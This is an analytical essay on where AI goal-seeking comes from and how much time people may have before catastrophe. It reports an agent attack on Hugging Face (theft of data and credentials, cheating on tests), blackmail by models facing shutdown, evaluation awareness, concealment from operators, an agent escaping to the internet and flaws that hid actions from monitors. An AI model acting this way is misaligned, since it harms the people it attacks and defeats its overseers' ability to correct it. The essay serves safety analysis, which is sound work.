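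The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but seldom about deceiving people. They wrote openly about cheating, and they cheated to pass a test they had been taking for at most a few days. The deceptive network described in 2019, by contrast, behaves well in training to protect a long-term goal. METR warns that it could have missed more careful deception by the agents.

### Who has checked the account of their training

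METR's investigation offers little evidence about how the agents came to behave this way, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly everything it read came from 7 July or later. Either way, the training runs in May were outside its scope.

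The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and describing the attackers too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose.

METR had already called for broader investigations. It wanted them to determine, among other things, whether specific reinforcement learning runs had reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders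 to have the kind of access given to US transport accident investigators.

So the evidence that training rewarded this behaviour comes from OpenAI alone. It is still fairly convincing, since a company has little to gain by overstating its own part in such an incident. OpenAI has a reason to present the incident as unusual, and calls it an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents to occur together. But its examples from training include ordinary office tasks, and a missing file was enough for an agent to start looking for a way around the rules.

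The incident was harmful but fell short of the catastrophe that orthonormal and Yudkowsky were arguing about. The agents took private code, data and credentials from Hugging Face and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. The attack slowed when many of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest. OpenAI later switched the research model off. People never permanently lost control, so the incident can't show which path will reach its danger threshold first. It can only help show where goal-seeking comes from at a lower level of danger.

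### Whether the goals were real

A sceptic could say that the agents were playing a part. Their messages often mention "the collective", "sacrifice" and "permadeath", and one agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" A model trained on a lot of science fiction might continue such a scene in the same style without having the goals its character expresses.

This objection is stronger against tests that researchers write themselves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.1 as a reasoning model, so heavy reinforcement learning on reasoning problems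 isn't necessary for this behaviour. A model might attempt blackmail only because it seems the likely next event in the story.

In a version of the scenario that invited Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect more blackmail when it identified the situation as a test. Still, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

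Training can also make models more likely to detect tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one reinforcement learning run. This makes test results harder to interpret. A model might behave well because it detects the test, or badly because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and thought about the scorer constantly, but METR found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of the test. The systems they attacked were real, and nobody had written a story in which agents find one another and rebel. Even if the agents were playing a role, their scaffolds carried out the commands they wrote. Hundreds of them worked towards the same result for days and changed their methods when something failed, which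 is what Soares means by a system wanting something.

A better argument for the sceptic is that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers get. A goal that mostly disappears when the instructions change seems closer to a role than to a fixed aim. However, the tendency might remain in the weights and return in a setting the instructions don't cover. In the Anthropic experiment on cheating, training the model to behave well in conversation made it look aligned there, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

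### Looking for goals inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone can't settle this dispute. An agent that fails may be pursuing a goal it can't reach, and an agent that behaves well in a safety test may be doing so for some purpose of its own. The team therefore combined behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internal activity.

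Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, move one square at a time through grids written out as text. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves it equally difficult, didn't significantly change the model's performance. That is what one would expect from a system that is trying to reach the goal, rather than one that has learned to favour certain layouts.

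On some grids, the model had to collect a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It also reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

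Nobody had asked the model to collect keys. Perhaps it had learned from stories and games that keys are usually worth having, or perhaps later training had rewarded it for picking up useful objects. Arghal and colleagues tested only the finished model, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Running the same grids on a base model and on the version its developers had trained further would be an easy way to find out.

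The researchers found a rough map of the grid inside the network, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and signs of plans several moves long. The model's moves mostly fitted this map, even where the map was wrong. Its internal activity contained more information about the overall layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. This is good evidence that the model represents a goal and uses it, but that goal was in the prompt. Nobody has yet used such methods to find a goal that a model carries from one prompt to the next.

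### Three readings of the record

One reading of this evidence is that the direct path came first, as orthonormal predicted. Companies rewarded their models for results, and the models they rewarded most for persistence broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI saw cheating and probing increase during training. In models trained only to predict, researchers have found planning only as far ahead as the end of a line of verse. People who favour this reading can also point to Brown and Young's agents, which developed lasting goals without pretraining.

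But we can't test orthonormal's claim about hardware from the record. Companies began using reinforcement learning on their best predictors as soon as it worked, so nobody has seen what those predictors would have done if companies had only made them larger. He may have been right about the order because of what developers wanted to build, regardless of hardware costs.

On another reading, the predictor came first and reinforcement learning only drew out what it already contained. R1-Zero improved enormously after training that gave it very little information compared with pretraining. The Anthropic experiment supports this reading because what the model had learned about the sort of person who cheats must have come mostly from text. The blackmail by GPT-4.1 also supports it. If the knowledge, the plans and the villainous character were already in the predictor, it seems odd to attribute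 the goal-seeking entirely to a short final stage of training.

This reading relies on the word "contained", which can mean very little. A predictor of human text contains some version of nearly everything people do, including giving up. Safety depends on which of these things a system does when it meets an obstacle, and OpenAI's records indicate that reinforcement learning changed that. The reading explains what the agents were able to do much better than it explains what they were inclined to do.

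The question may also be badly posed, because the companies that enlarge predictors now turn the same weights into agents. Prediction and reinforcement learning may both have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, in a way that makes it meaningless to attribute the attack to only one of them. This reading fits the history best, and it explains why supporters of the other two can both find evidence for their side.

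Even though the paths merged, the question is still meaningful if orthonormal's claim is only that a converted predictor has a lower danger threshold than a pure one. The incident gives that claim some support.

That support would be stronger if OpenAI's chart of probing started with the base model. The chart covers only part of one training run, so it shows that probing increased but not how common it was before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI could measure this by giving the base model and the finished model the same impossible tasks in a secure scaffold. If both were equally able to break the rules and did so equally often, that would favour the view that the predictor came first. If the base model mostly gave up or went off topic, the finished model's extra persistence would have to come from the later training.

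## How the order affects the time between capable systems and catastrophe

People stayed in control during the attack on Hugging Face and had weeks afterwards to study it. They might have less time with a more capable system, depending partly on what already exists when goal-seeking appears.

People can use only part of the time between the first capable systems and a catastrophe to prepare. They need to know which systems are dangerous and have something similar to study while it is still too weak to do great harm, so a ten-year interval is little help if the dangerous design appears in the last month.

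Goal-seeking could arrive in any of these ways:

- Someone invents a new goal-directed design after companies have filled the world with hardware for predictors.
- Developers add goal-directed training to predictors step by step.
- Strong predictors exist for years before anyone builds good agents.
- Goal-seeking emerges inside a predictor, and at first nobody notices.

### What an owner could run on the first day

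AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when somebody writes the software. The first powerful system can then become many almost at once. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while.

Suppose a company has a million chips, and a new method lets it run a system that works as fast as a skilled person on just 1,000 of them. The company can then run 1,000 copies at once. Running around the clock, they do 24,000 hours of work on the first day, about as much as one person does in 12 years of full-time work.

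If the method needed all one million chips, the company would start with one copy. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, the company would reach 1,000 copies in three years. The overhang therefore removes three years in which people could have watched a few expensive systems at work. But 1,000 copies won't finish a project 1,000 times faster, because some steps depend on others and experiments take time.

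The history of chess programs gives some idea of whether a factor of 1,000 is realistic. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to the 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at that level on a 1994 PC. The post puts the gain from better algorithms at about a factor of 100, and includes a guess that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. A thousandfold overhang is at the top of that range, which is extrapolated from chess alone. Chess programs based on neural networks also lose more of their strength on slow hardware than other chess programs do.

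Even without a new method, the hardware used to train a model is free to run it afterward. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, but chips run about half as efficiently during generation, so the computers that trained GPT-4 on roughly 10¹³ tokens could have generated about 1.5 × 10¹³ in the same time. If a million tokens replace an hour and a half of human work, as Ord guessed for o3, that is about 11,000 years of work. GPT-4 couldn't do most of that work, but the owner of a model capable of it would have the chips to do it.

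*taboo compute overhang* reports that the author's friends defined "overhang" in different ways, most often as enough hardware for human-level AI already existing. A reply suggests a narrower definition, in which one or a few easy insights would let people build AGI with far less compute than the largest training runs so far. The narrower definition is more useful here because it specifies that the insights are what is missing.

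Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the web spread quickly because people already had computers and modems, and argues that spare computing capacity for AI has given way to scarcity. But chips already in use still count towards an overhang if a much better AI design comes along, because the design's owner can reassign them to run it.

orthonormal saw an advantage in AI that needs enormous amounts of compute. In a line quoted in the 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he wrote that "it at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". If the first transformative system needs nearly every chip its owner has, the owner can't run thousands of copies.

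That post's own concern was an overhang of money. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on equipment. Any of them could have paid for a model 100 times larger, and the post predicted such projects within months. GPT-4, which used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3 by Epoch AI's estimates, came out almost three years after GPT-3. Commenters attributed some of the delay to disbelief, since few laboratories thought larger models would work so well. An overhang can therefore last for years after someone points it out. The next one might be shorter, because companies now believe in AI and have already connected the chips.

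### A new design in a world full of hardware

Byrnes expects a very large overhang. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. His reasons are that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, and that the same kind of brain that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, science and rockets. In 2025 he guessed that somebody would find a way to build such AI within 5 to 25 years.

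He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022, which is under a tenth of what GPT-3 took. One gaming graphics card might be enough to run a system at human level and speed, in which case the company with a million chips could run about a million copies.

Once the new design does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take at most 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years. A single training run might go from impressive to superintelligent within a week. He argues that a language model becomes useful early by imitating human text, while a brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Nobody outside a small field would pay it much attention until it could do something language models can't, and by then most of the research needed for superintelligence would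 be done.

On this view, the interval could look long if counted from the first capable language models, but very little of it would be useful, because people would have spent those years studying systems unlike the one that mattered. Byrnes also thinks tens of thousands of groups would have enough hardware to train the new design, which would make it hard to keep under control.

Critics expect people to see weak versions of the new design first, and expect developers to combine it with language models or train it partly to imitate human data. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, so it would run in a large data centre long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. AI progress would then continue on its existing trend, or perhaps speed up.

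Byrnes, who doubts that imitation would help, replies that his prediction only covers what happens after a new design overtakes language models, so it doesn't yet apply if a mixture is no better than a language model. He compares today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. His critics point out that this comparison counts against him, since it implies that language models will do a large share of human work before anything replaces them.

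Another argument for gradual change is that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful separately. But people who copy a finished design may add the parts in a different order. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place.

One of the critics estimated how much compute it takes to go from skilled to superhuman. He measured skill at Go in standard deviations, a standard unit for how far someone is from the average. A skilled player might be 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, which leaves a gap of 5.5. The increase in compute needed to cross it is

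10^(5.5 / gain in skill from each tenfold increase in compute)

AlphaZero's method gained roughly two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, so closing the gap at that rate would take between 24 and 560 times as much compute. The critic expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so closing the gap would take about 38,000 times as much.

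With a thousandfold overhang, the owner could cross the smaller gap using chips already on hand, delayed only by training. The larger gap would use up the overhang and then need another 38-fold increase in compute, which would take about 19 months at tenfold growth a year. A jump as fast as the one Byrnes describes therefore needs both a large overhang and a design that improves steeply with compute. He has reasons for expecting both, but nobody has built a system that could test either.

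### Adding goals to predictors step by step

Christiano expects gradual change whichever design comes first. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling in four years requires about 19%, so people would see an economy unlike any in history before the one-year doubling began.

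Christiano reasoned in an essay that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that there will be earlier systems, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

His examples include the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical but didn't produce nearly as much power then. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods.

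Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to grow more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Only a small number of genes changed between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans gained abilities in a vast range of new subjects. He therefore thinks there must be small design changes that greatly increase generality, and that AI researchers might also come across one.

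The order affects this dispute because Yudkowsky made an exception for predictors. He granted that gradient descent moves somewhat closer to Christiano's pattern if the whole system is a large stack of transformers, but said that something like MuZero, which searches ahead, is different. The combined path starts with a stack of transformers and adds reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so it falls between the two cases.

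So far, progress on the combined path has been fairly gradual by human standards. In 2023, AutoGPT got stuck on most tasks, and by 2026 models could finish many software tasks that take people hours. At each stage, researchers could study an agent somewhat weaker than the next one. They saw models cheat on programming tests before they saw hundreds of agents attack a company. Adding goals step by step makes more of the interval usable mainly because it lets researchers study these weaker agents first.

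Christiano suggested in 2023 how much such evidence should count. Suppose that people who expect a sudden jump have no particular view about how large AI revenue will be beforehand, so it could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a range of six factors of ten. Each time revenue grows by a factor of ten without a jump, their theory loses a sixth of its original probability. Anthropic alone was earning about $33 billion a year in the first half of 2026, about 3.5 factors of ten above the bottom of the range. By this reasoning, the odds should have moved towards gradual change by a factor of about 2.4.

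Byrnes objected that his theory doesn't predict how much money language models will make, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays. He doesn't count language models as early versions of AGI. Christiano replied that if these models transform the world first, takeoff will have been gradual whether or not anyone calls them AGI. I think Byrnes is right that revenue of this size is weak evidence about a design nobody has invented. It is more relevant to Yudkowsky's doubt that AI could get past regulation and habit quickly enough to have a large economic effect before catastrophe.

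### Strong predictors before good agents

Good forecasts and plans could accumulate in the same way as hardware, creating a planning overhang. A predictor that is excellent at planning but doesn't act is harmless by itself, but the first competent agent could use it to decide what to do. An agent with access to strong predictors could therefore skip the stage in which early agents are ambitious but ineffective. People once expected failures at that stage to give plenty of warning.

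Some people conclude that developers should build agents sooner and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the available plans are still poor. The same reasoning counts against some safety research. Suppose a better understanding of a predictor raises its planning from below human level to human level. People gain little, because they can already plan that well, but an agent that relies on the predictor gains a lot.

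DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that ability can build up unused in a predictive model, since a little reinforcement learning drew so much out of its base model. But DeepSeek released R1 only a month after the base model, so the ability didn't go unused for long. Companies turn predictors into goal-directed systems so quickly that a ten-year planning overhang now seems unlikely unless they agree to stop, as they would under a proposal like Scientist AI. Anyone who defends such an agreement has to explain what happens if it breaks down after predictors have improved for ten years.

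Another weakness of the advice to hurry is that hurrying also increases the stock of hardware. Agents that earn money pay for more chips, so the overhang doesn't shrink just because people use it sooner. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

The same page argues that using up the hardware wouldn't guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might discover algorithms that let thousands of faster AIs run on the same machines. Such efficiency gains are probably possible, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. The page adds that building agents earlier doesn't teach anyone how to give them the right goals, and that some of the research on that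 has to happen in sequence, so adding people wouldn't speed it up.

An earlier start would help if researchers learned more from weak agents than they would have learned in the time lost. They learned a good deal from the agents of 2025 and 2026 about cheating and about how agents cooperate without permission. Those agents also brought in the money that is paying for much larger successors.

### Goals that nobody announces

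If a lasting goal emerges in a model that developers trained only to predict, the model may already have millions of users. The dangerous part of the interval between capable systems and catastrophe could then begin without a new product launch, and the model's owner would have no reason to treat that training run differently from earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's remarks on concealment explain why people might learn of an AI's goals late. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant from its operators would probably not act, because it would expect to get caught. A slightly more capable version that was very certain it could hide everything would no longer have that reason to wait. A gradual gain in ability would therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour. Until then, a company might cite the model's spotless record as evidence that it was safe, although a dangerous model that was waiting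 to act would have the same record.

This scenario depends on an AI that accurately judges its chances of success. Weak deceivers should sometimes overestimate themselves and get caught, especially if many companies train many different models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, which suggests that clumsy attempts may come well before skilful ones. That is reassuring only if the skilful system develops from the clumsy ones and doesn't learn from records of how people caught them.

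A company needs time to notice harmful behavior by its models, even when it knows that they pursue goals. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. It learned how its training had rewarded similar methods only when it went back through the records. A company that thought its model only made predictions would have less reason to look for such behavior.

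If orthonormal is right, deliberate projects will build AI that pursues goals before goal-seeking can emerge in predictive models. That order would be an advantage for the time available before catastrophe, because people who deliberately build agents at least know to watch them.

### Why economic growth may be a poor clock

Christiano measures takeoff by world output, which governments already record. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks this measure could mislead people about how much time they have. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. That point could come years before or after growth speeds up.

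One reason is that technologies take a long time to raise output. Companies have to design products, test them, build factories and displace competitors that have already paid for theirs. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it could still advise a political faction. It might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials that the existing safeguards were good enough and then wait.

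Yudkowsky also argues that regulation would limit AI's effect on the economy. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day in 2021, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly have gotten anyone vaccinated sooner. He expects economic output to stay close to its trend until the world ends.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and anyone else would have found this very hard to reverse. But world output didn't start to grow much faster until around 1850. One reader replied that faster growth was visible earlier in national figures. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Someone watching the leading country would have had more warning than someone watching the whole world, though not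 as much as they might have wanted.

Kokotajlo would rather ask whether small failures come before large ones, whether the important systems differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has already become. These are harder to measure than economic output, but they are closer to what people need in order to respond. In 2026, for example, the failures came before any clear change in world growth.

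### Whether warnings buy time

After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

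On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from inside a training run. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, so the training pause lasted at most 11 days.

OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause add up to at most 25 days. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 17% in that time. The pauses delayed progress by less than 25 days, because they stopped only some of the work and suppliers kept building data centres.

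The company used the September pause to bar its training systems from the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Separately, METR and Redwood Research reported finding weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

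All this makes it harder for agents to escape, but it does much less to change what they pursue, which was the problem in July. Research on how to change that will probably take longer than 11 days.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was expensive for OpenAI and shows that a warning can override a commercial plan. But cancelling a release mainly protects people from what a model might do when customers use it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

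In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that operators who saw an AI avoiding things they disliked would probably be pleased with it. If they weren't pleased, they would back off and fail to fix it, and somebody else would go ahead. The companies reacted better than he first predicted, recognising the incidents as bad news within weeks, but they then went ahead themselves. So far, warnings have led to delays of weeks and better security.

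A worse incident might gain more time. Yudkowsky observed that the world's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was far out of proportion to its response to smaller attacks. But he also noted that Covid, a disaster everyone could see, still didn't lead governments to build enough vaccine factories. A large response to an AI disaster wouldn't necessarily be useful.

### Rivals and the price of a safer method

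In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. More would follow as better algorithms and chips reduced the computing power needed. On this view, if the leader heeds a warning and waits, its caution alone can delay catastrophe only until its rivals catch up.

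orthonormal's point about compute also applies to safety. Suppose that a safer way of training costs ten times as much as the ordinary way. If the ordinary way already takes most of the leader's computers, and the leader has ten times as much compute as anyone else, it can use the safer method and still finish no later than its nearest rival. Rivals can't simply rush ahead with the cheap method, because they can't afford that yet either.

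With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a method that needs ten times as much compute delays a developer by a year, and one that needs twice as much delays it by between three and four months. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable reasoning model four months later. If that is a typical lead, the leader could use a method that needs about twice as much compute and stay ahead, but not one that needs ten times as much.

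With a hardware overhang, a dangerous system might need only a thousandth of the leader's chips, so the leader could easily use ten times as many for a safer one. But a rival with a hundredth of the leader's chips could also build the dangerous version as soon as it learned the method. Any extra time therefore depends on keeping the method secret, and Byrnes expects secrecy to gain the leader months at best.

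Companies could also agree to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Compliance with such an agreement would be much easier to check on the combined path, where a few companies need enormous data centres, than with a design that runs on a gaming card.

### AI that speeds up AI research

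AI could shorten the interval by helping to build better AI. Whether this feeds on itself depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each doubling of their ability makes them work twice as fast. If each doubling also takes *k* times as much work as the one before, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k* / 2

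With *k* at 1.5, successive doublings take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7 months. Any number of them would fit into four years, until something else, such as the supply of chips, limited progress. With *k* at 2, each doubling takes as long as the last. With *k* at 3, they take 12 months, 18 months and 27 months, so the loop slows down.

People still do much of the research, which limits the effect. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. So the speedup from a loop like this could look small until quite late. The 26% is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. AI may also speed up the work that people lead, which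 this calculation leaves out.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Work that requires judgement has been harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the share of code an AI writes may be a poor measure of its share of the research.

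Amodei writes that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". If this process were already sustaining itself, we would expect progress to be speeding up. But Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, even though companies have been adding money, chips and help from AI. The problems may be getting harder about as fast as the extra help arrives. Self-improvement may also be at an early stage and about to speed up, since most of the help from AI is less than a year old.

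The combined path starts this loop early, because companies train their agents on code and their own researchers are among the first to use them. Researchers who had only predictors would get some of the same help, but they would have to carry out each step themselves. Byrnes gives the loop less weight than Yudkowsky does. He expects that by the time the brain-like systems he envisions could take over AI research, they could also take over nearly everything else, so the extra speed would shorten an interval that was already almost over.
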